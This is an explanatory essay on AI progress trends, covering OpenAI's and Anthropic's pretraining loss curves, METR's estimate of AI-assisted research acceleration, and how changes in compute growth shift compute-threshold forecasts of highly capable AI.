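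Uncertainty about how long people need for each task affects the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

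The ECI scores of individual companies give another reason to credit new training methods. In a later addition to the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that only OpenAI's models had begun improving faster in 2024, at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. If faster growth in computing power across the industry had been the cause, the two companies should have sped up at about the same time. The different dates fit better with each company speeding up once it got reinforcement learning to work at scale.

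### OpenAI's loss curve

The second break is in pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, models that have finished pretraining but not yet had reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code held out of the training data. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to a Chinese news article (虎嗅网, *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速*, 2026). The loss fell below 0.8 in 2026.

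In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the data, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model with an even lower loss. The size of the change is uncertain because OpenAI published data on only 13 models, few of them from after the break. METR estimates the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

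The measurements could also be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress in 2024. It could not create a bend in 2026, because the new tokenizer had been in use for almost two years by then.

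### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

The bend is surprising because loss should fall more and more slowly when compute grows at a constant rate. If compute starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor of *m* each year, the scaling law becomes

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*₀⁻ᵇ × *m*⁻ᵇᵗ

The reducible loss, the part above the floor *L*₀, falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute fall gets smaller. If compute grows fivefold a year and the exponent is 0.05, the reducible loss falls by 7.7 per cent a year. A reducible loss of 0.50 would fall by 0.039 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.033 in the third.

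For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, effective compute would have to grow by seven times as many orders of magnitude a year. If it had been growing fivefold a year, it would have to grow almost 80,000-fold a year, which is impossible. The effective compute of OpenAI's base models had therefore probably been growing much more slowly than that before 2026. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the steeper fall would require 17-fold growth a year. That is close to the 15-fold growth a developer gets when compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year. On this reading, the flat years before 2026 need explaining, rather than the steeper fall that followed.

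### Catching up after two lean years

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for them. OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all of that research, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, in several quick steps. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

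OpenAI's figures support this account. Loss fell by 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's table. It then barely changed for almost three years, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. The exception was GPT-4.5, which reached 0.876 in February 2025. GPT-5.5 only roughly matched that a year or so later, so some of the fall in 2026 returned loss to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

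The change also looks smaller when only the lowest loss to date is counted. That record fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 0.761 in November 2026. The rate of decline rose fourfold, which is at the bottom of METR's range, but it was still below the 0.08 a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

If OpenAI had continued from GPT-4 at the pace of the previous year, slowing gradually as the scaling law predicts, its models' loss would have fallen to 0.67 by November 2026 assuming a floor of zero, or 0.73 assuming a floor of 0.6. GPT-6.2 Astra had not quite reached either figure, so the 2026 models may not be ahead of the older trend. This calculation relies on two early models, and the step between them may have been unusually large.

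Catch-up also fits what is known about OpenAI's chip supply, which was tight in early 2025 but far larger by the end of the year. The main weakness of gw's account is that it relies on company remarks and what people in the field believe, because OpenAI has not published the compute used for each model. If the account is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips.

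### More compute and better methods

Compute must have contributed to the fall, since GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 4.5 times as much as GPT-4.5. If GPT-6.2 Astra used about as much as GPT-6 Astra, and algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, effective compute rose about 31-fold in the 21 months after GPT-4.5. Whether that is enough to explain the fall from 0.876 to 0.761 depends on the exponent and the floor in the scaling law. The table shows the increase in effective compute needed in four cases.

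| Floor of the loss | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1,500-fold | 11-fold |

In three of the four cases, ordinary growth in compute and ordinary progress in algorithms would have been enough. In the fourth, OpenAI would have needed a very large improvement in its methods or data. Outsiders can't tell which case applies without knowing the exponent and the floor for OpenAI's code sample.

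Anthropic's 2026 models are better evidence that methods can matter more than the size of the run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, and that many of the models under that threshold used far less. A model under the threshold used at most about nine times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, even on Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Sonnet, and possibly no more.

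Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth of models' abilities, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Algorithmic efficiency therefore depends partly on compute that isn't counted in the total for the final run.

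Kaplan has seen data that outsiders have not, though Anthropic was arguing at the time that regulators should not rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2 gives some independent support, since it scored 15 points higher than GPT-4 on ECI with about a seventh of the training compute. Its compute is easier to estimate than that of most leading models because anyone can download it, which makes its parameter count public.

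### Research done with AI

AI may now be speeding up the search for better methods. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 per cent, according to 虎嗅网. Some researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining said important ideas had come from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

This help probably came too late to start the break, because a model released around March 2026 must have begun pretraining earlier, when the agents were weaker. But the help could explain some of the progress later in the year.

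The most detailed investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including figures on training compute. They estimated that since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

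*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The finding about compute is more solid, because METR could compare the growth in compute directly with the growth in scores. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

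nostalgebraist's account of the 2024 break offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may simply have received the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had received a year earlier. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found another way to read METR's chart, as a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mythos was probably much larger than its predecessor, so compute may have caused part of the jump even if it didn't cause the steeper slope.

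Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI-assisted research caused much of the acceleration. If progress could go only as fast as its slowest-growing input, more research labor would have achieved little without faster growth in compute. But progress roughly doubled in speed, which Davidson takes as evidence against a strict compute bottleneck, though not against one that appears later. For example, some algorithms may work only in very large models, and researchers would need larger training runs to discover their benefits.

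The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. One of the policy's thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than compute or another input, is plausibly responsible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The case for this is weaker if progress sped up only because the company was late in scaling up reinforcement learning.

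### Anthropic's loss curve

In December 2026, Anthropic published losses for its models, which can be compared with OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It stayed at 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model that November.

The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November model. This doubling depends on the newest models. If the second period ends at Claude Opus 5.5, which had a loss of 0.243 in September, the rate is only 0.017 a year, no faster than before.

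METR also concluded that Anthropic's loss seemed to be falling faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. A rough calculation supports this. OpenAI's loss fell about 2 per cent a year before the break and 19 per cent a year after it, while Anthropic's fell about 7 per cent a year and then 18. The companies tested their models on different data, so these percentages are only loosely comparable.

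The comparison suggests that catch-up accounts for much of OpenAI's sevenfold change, but catch-up can't explain why Anthropic's loss may also have sped up. Larger models, better methods and AI-assisted research could all have contributed.

### Why capability scores did not bend in 2026

If lower loss makes models more capable, other measures should also have changed slope in early 2026. METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index, MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes MCI. Anthropic's data show how far loss and capability can diverge. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses can't be compared with each other, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one.

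| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. They gained 27 points in the nineteen months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. So the models improved faster, at about 24 points a year compared with 17, in the period when their loss barely changed.

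Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, but models also differ in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Reinforcement learning can improve this second skill without changing the base model. ECI and MCI scores depend on both skills because models are allowed to write at length. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, overall ability could have grown steadily while the loss curve bent sharply.

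METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. The hypothesis fits OpenAI's scores well and explains why ability sped up in 2024 without a fall in loss. But the indexes may also have understated progress in 2026, because a benchmark can't measure further gains once the best models solve nearly every question.

A smooth fall in loss can also bring sudden gains on particular problems. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year before they began solving one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Averaging over many benchmarks would make such a change look gradual.

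### What compute still predicts

With a fixed method, more compute reliably lowers the loss, and Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. For example, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained before adding large-scale reasoning training, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored about ten points higher on AECI. But o1 had already gained more than that from reinforcement learning on a base model with the same loss as GPT-4o's.

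A forecaster who watches only the compute of the largest runs can't tell when developers will find a new use for it, as they did with reasoning models. Forecasters can also overestimate progress by assuming that pretraining compute will keep growing. Someone who expected OpenAI's to grow fivefold a year after GPT-4, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, would have predicted a loss by the end of 2025 of between 0.73, if the loss floor is zero, and 0.83, if it is 0.5. GPT-5.2's loss was still close to 0.91, because OpenAI had the chips to train larger models but did not use them to improve pretraining until the following year.

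Total research compute is probably a better guide to capability than the size of a single training run, because it also covers experiments and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025, while the source of its progress shifted from pretraining to reasoning. Steady growth in compute let developers keep improving their models, but the timing of the gains depended on what they had learned to do with that compute.

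## What would a change of slope do to forecasts of highly capable systems?

A lasting change in the growth of training compute would move the expected arrival of highly capable AI by months if such systems are close, and by years if they are far away. The shift would be larger if progress in algorithms slowed along with compute growth. Past forecasts were fairly accurate about the cost of the largest training runs and were wrong mainly because they underestimated progress in algorithms.

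### The threshold method

Forecasts based on compute usually have two parts. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute it would take to train a system with a given ability, such as doing any job that a person can do at a computer. The forecaster then projects how much effective compute the largest training run will use each year. The forecast date for the system is the year when the projection reaches the estimate.

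Nobody knows where the threshold is, so forecasters spread their belief over a range of values. Suppose *F*(*x*) is the probability that *x* OOM of effective compute are enough, and the largest run in year *t* has *E*(*t*) OOM. Then

chance of arrival by year *t* = *F*(*E*(*t*))

The chance that highly capable systems arrive in a given year is roughly that year's growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, times the probability per order of magnitude that the compute threshold for such systems lies just ahead. A steeper slope raises this chance because the largest training run passes more possible thresholds in a year.

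In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) applied this method to transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took the possible thresholds, or anchors, from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and another was the computation in all the animal brains of evolutionary history. Others assumed a model about as powerful as the brain but differed in the length of the tasks it has to learn from, which ranged from seconds to years. The median arrival date was 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the brain-sized model with tasks of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

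In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the method in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His median threshold for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He added a lower threshold for AI that can readily do 20 per cent of those tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess was that the two thresholds were 4 OOM apart, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

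The evidence for the size of that gap was thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap, which suggests 5 orders of magnitude (OOM). Human brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. In people, a brain 10 per cent larger goes with roughly 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would, "extrapolating heroically", add 120. A model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute, or about 2 OOM.

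Davidson first calculated how long rising investment alone would take to cross the gap. Effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers took a rising share of the world's AI chips, then by 0.4 once that share could rise no further. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take eight years. In a fuller simulation, the crossing took twelve years without help from AI, and five when AI did a growing part of the research. Across many simulations with different inputs, the median crossing time was three years, and the median date for full automation was 2043.

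### How the assumptions have fared

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars. Grok 4 cost about $1 billion in 2025, at the same rental price that gives $1.8 billion for GPT-6 Astra. That was a good forecast, made when the largest language model had cost around $5 million to train. Cotra expected spending to double every two years after 2025, or grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, which already looks too slow.

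Davidson's assumption about the world's total spending on AI compute has been less accurate. He expected this spending to double about every three years once companies and governments recognised AI's potential, but Nvidia's AI sales have been doubling about every 16 months.

The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which both forecasts assumed would double every two and a half years, or grow 1.3-fold a year. The measured rate is about threefold a year. Over six years, the assumed rate multiplies effective compute by about 5 and the measured rate by about 730. Astral Codex Ten traces Cotra's figure to a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. But matching AlexNet was an easy task on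 which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and efficiency has improved much faster at the frontier.

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute will grow about 2.5-fold a year. Measured growth is 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's forecast date for full automation was about 2030.

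Faster growth alone moved the central date from 2040 to late 2034, which is only part of that change. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which lowered the threshold for full automation by almost 4 OOM. That guess affects the forecast about as much as all the data on slopes, and it is much harder to check.

Forecasters can also accept a model's inputs without accepting its result. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated several quantities in Cotra's model. Their estimates implied about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave 3.75 per cent. They may have doubted that any amount of compute would be enough, a possibility the model barely allows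 for.

### What different slopes do to the date

Suppose a system needs 4 OOM more effective compute than the largest run has today, and algorithms improve threefold a year, or 0.48 OOM. Fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.70 OOM, for a total of 1.18 OOM a year, so the system arrives after 4 ÷ 1.18, or 3.4 years. In the last column of the table, the threshold is unknown and spread evenly over the next 10 OOM, with a 10 per cent chance in each.

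| Yearly growth of compute | Algorithms | Effective compute, OOM a year | Years to gain 4 OOM | Chance of arrival in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times a year | 1.48 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 5 times | 3 times a year | 1.18 | 3.4 | 12% |
| 2 times | 3 times a year | 0.78 | 5.1 | 8% |
| 2 times | slow in proportion to compute | 0.51 | 7.9 | 5% |

Doubling the yearly growth factor of training compute brings the forecast arrival of highly capable systems forward by only eight months, because algorithms already supply two fifths of the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows only twofold a year, the forecast moves back by 21 months when algorithms keep improving at the same rate, and by four and a half years when they slow in proportion.

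If the system hasn't arrived after the first year, the chance of arrival is higher in each later year, because the largest run has ruled out the lowest thresholds. After four years of fivefold growth, the largest run would have covered 4.7 of the 10 orders of magnitude, and the chance of arrival in the fifth year would be 22 per cent.

A one-time jump in compute brings every threshold forward by the same amount of time. If developers suddenly used four times as much compute and then returned to fivefold growth, they would gain 0.6 OOM, or about six months. A lasting rise from fivefold to tenfold growth saves more time on distant thresholds, with a gain of eight months on one 4 OOM away and 21 months on one 10 OOM away. For nearby thresholds, it therefore matters little whether an apparent acceleration is a jump or a new slope.

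The same arithmetic applies to a later slowdown. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year after that, which is roughly how fast the world's AI computing power is growing now. A threshold 4 OOM away would then arrive six months to a year later than on the old trend, and one 8 OOM away would arrive 1.7 to 3.6 years later. The lower figure in each range assumes that algorithms keep improving at a steady rate, and the higher one assumes that their progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

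There are two reasons to expect progress in algorithms to slow at least somewhat. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute, and some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stop growing, developers don't get the larger gain.

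Davidson thinks the second effect is probably small, because he believes companies measure algorithmic progress over short periods in which compute has not grown much. In another invented example, a company triples its compute in a year and finds that its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. They would still be 2.5 times as efficient if tested at the old scale. The proportional case in the table therefore depends mainly on experiments. It would be too pessimistic if companies could run more useful experiments with the same chips, or if AI systems became much better at choosing which ones to run.

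### Is arrival likeliest before compute growth slows?

If the chance that highly capable systems arrive in a given year depends on the slope, it should be highest while compute is growing fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Companies can go from spending very little on AI to spending a noticeable share of national income only once. Aschenbrenner thought that if this expansion did not produce highly capable systems within five to ten years, they might be a long way off.

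Benjamin Todd made a similar case in a March 2025 essay, which he recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The essay argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models act as agents would all keep driving progress through 2028, but that after about 2030, limits on money, chips and power would make each further gain harder.

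The argument holds for the chance in any single year, provided the threshold is about equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. With the threshold spread over 10 OOM and a slowdown at the end of 2028, the yearly chance is 12 per cent before the slowdown and about 7 to 9 per cent immediately after it. The two years before the slowdown are therefore the most likely individual years, but the system would probably arrive after the slowdown, because those two years add up to only 24 per cent.

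A different distribution can reverse even the claim about single years. Suppose the forecaster's belief about the threshold follows a bell curve centred 6 OOM away, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of arrival in 2028, the last year of fast growth, is under 3 per cent. The yearly chance peaks at 17 per cent around 2033, when the largest run reaches the middle of the curve, even though effective compute is growing a quarter more slowly by then. The argument that arrival is most likely before the slowdown therefore depends on believing that the threshold may well be close, which the compute trend can't show.

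Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the method. He didn't trust the biological anchors, and expected researchers to find new approaches that no measure of effective compute would capture. As Astral Codex Ten describes his view, highly capable systems could arrive early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something else replaced it. No replacement has appeared so far. But a threshold estimated for current methods is still only an upper bound if better ones exist, so a compute slowdown is weaker evidence that these systems will arrive later.

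AI's contribution to research further weakens the argument. If AI systems do enough of this research, algorithms could improve faster even as compute growth slows, and growth in effective compute might not slow at all. METR tentatively found that AI assistance had sped up progress at Anthropic by late 2026, which makes this possibility more serious than it was when Aschenbrenner wrote.

### When fast growth is bad news

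When OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was growing tenfold a year, many readers took it as a reason to expect highly capable AI sooner. Greg Brockman used the trend to argue that such systems might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data support the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less likely to last.

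Suppose the best models gain 10 points on some test in five years. A forecaster who believes that compute doubled each year divides those points by 1.5 OOM and gets 6.6 points per OOM. If compute grew tenfold each year instead, the same gain took 5 OOM, which is 2 points per OOM. If growth later slows to a doubling each year, the forecaster should expect 0.6 points a year instead of 2.

Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation because people usually react this way in other fields. For example, when spending on drug research rises steeply but the number of new drugs does not, people in the industry worry about its future.

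Garfinkel also described what it would take to defend the optimistic reading. Someone would have to estimate the necessary compute from evidence unrelated to past returns, such as the human brain, then show that developers would reach that amount before growth slowed and that having it would be nearly sufficient to build the system. Fast growth would then simply bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. Two years later, Cotra attempted roughly this argument in a report.

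Forecasters disagree because they estimate the threshold in different ways. If the estimate comes from biology, learning that compute is growing faster doesn't change it, so the predicted arrival date moves closer. If the estimate is extrapolated from past returns to compute, the same finding raises the threshold.

Garfinkel's reasoning now supports earlier dates for highly capable systems. Since GPT-3, the largest known training run has grown more slowly than the fivefold trend, while the best models have improved faster since 2024. A forecaster who assumed fivefold growth would therefore have overestimated the training compute behind this progress. Part of the difference is compute used outside the final run, such as for experiments, so the returns to a developer's total compute may not have risen as much.

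### Models that include a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon, the length of software task at which AI succeeds half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments alone:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

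Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. The division by *A*^β means that improvements get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. If training and experimental compute grow together, this gives

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

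where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for a one per cent rise in training compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

The result holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods at several sizes. A single value of about 0.45 fitted both families well, though the gains seemed to flatten slightly for the largest models. They called the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

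They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033, or by seven years if AI had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The delay is longer at the higher success rate because AI would spend more of the time needed to reach it under slow growth.

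Allowing for human researchers' contribution to algorithms barely changes the result. Halving the growth rate of compute would then slow the horizon's growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. Assuming that γ falls as compute grows has a much larger effect, increasing the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

Later evidence doesn't fit the model well. The model is based on the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. But horizons began growing faster in late 2024, and OpenAI's total computing power showed no comparable acceleration, so compute growth alone can't have set the pace. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI itself speeds up research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their forecasts hold only until that begins. The delays are best read as estimates of what would happen if experiments remain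 the bottleneck.

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also extrapolates time horizons but accounts for AI speeding up its own development. One of its creators used a median doubling time of 5.5 months for the horizon, and estimated that AI was then speeding up software research by only about 10%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.

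Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14 hours in spring 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or 20 months at 5.5 months each. If each doubling took twice as long from the start, it would take 39 months. Measured horizons may exaggerate how much work an AI can do in practice, so the measured horizon needed for a month of real work could be several doublings higher.

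Epoch AI's GATE, published in March 2025, models the whole economy. In GATE, investment buys compute and better algorithms, effective compute determines the share of work that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. GATE therefore calculates the growth rate of compute, whereas Cotra chose it in advance. If AI becomes much more valuable as it approaches full automation, funding for more compute could arrive just when a simple projection has compute growth slowing. GATE can't show that investors would recognise that value in time, or that builders could supply the chips and power quickly enough.

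In September 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI gave forecasts up to 2040, discussing the automation of coding and economic growth of 10 per cent a year. They were extremely uncertain about anything after 2035. Most estimates put the slowdown in compute growth before then, so their uncertainty covers the years in which a change of slope would matter most.

### How well have forecasters done?

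Forecasts of compute have sometimes been very accurate. Around 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a story about the coming years in which the best model of 2024 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Filan noticed that this is the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

Most forecasts of AI ability have underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in December 2024 when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated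 solution to one of those problems, and Todd thinks the solution is probably correct.

By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

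Short-range forecasts look much more accurate. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 with the results at the end of that year. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. Their largest error was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where they underestimated the result by 20 points.

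A wrong slope can explain both records. An error of 0.2 OOM a year in effective compute is hard to notice after one year, but it adds up to a factor of ten after five. The scores concern benchmarks and revenue, so a forecaster could get all of them right and still be wrong by several OOM about the threshold for doing all cognitive work.

One of the forecasting mistakes Todd describes concerned a change of slope. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at the faster rate that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends. Progress continued at the faster rate, and his forecasts were too low. They improved by the end of 2025, when he gave the new trend more weight.

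### Updating on an apparent break

A forecaster who sees a possible break has to decide how much weight to give the new slope. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of the new slope = earlier odds × how much better the new slope explains the data

Suppose training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 0.70 OOM, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that growth has slowed to twofold, or 0.30 OOM. Two years of new models then give an estimated slope of 0.45 OOM a year, with a standard error of 0.12. This estimate is 1.25 standard errors above the slower slope and 2.1 below the faster one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the data are about four times as likely under the slower slope. The forecaster's odds were four to one against a slowdown, so the two slopes are now equally likely.

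With only one year of data, the standard error would be about 0.33. The same estimate would be only 1.2 times as likely under the new slope as under the old one, and the probability of the new slope would rise from 20 to just 23 per cent.

The next step is to work out the chance of arrival under each slope and average the results, weighted by the probability of each slope. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 10 OOM and algorithms improve threefold a year, the chance of arrival within five years is 59 per cent under the old slope and 39 per cent under the new one. The weighted average was 55 per cent before the two years of data and is 49 per cent after them. Fairly convincing evidence of a large slowdown therefore lowers the forecast by six percentage points, much less than most people's uncertainty about the threshold. If algorithmic progress would also slow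 under the new slope, the forecast falls from 52 to 42 per cent.

Averaging the old and new slopes works poorly when the threshold is nearly known. A system 4 OOM away would arrive in 3.4 years on the old slope and 5.1 years on the new one. The average slope gives 4.1 years, which would be wrong on either slope. A forecaster who has to publish a single number may still choose one in between, as Todd did, because it limits the largest possible error. But it's better to publish both dates with their probabilities, and to update those probabilities as new models come out.

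The starting probability of slower growth should come from evidence about the inputs. If chip orders had already fallen and lenders had withdrawn, the forecaster might have started at 50 per cent instead of 20. The same two years of data would then raise the probability of slower growth to 80 per cent, and the chance of arrival within five years would be 43 per cent.
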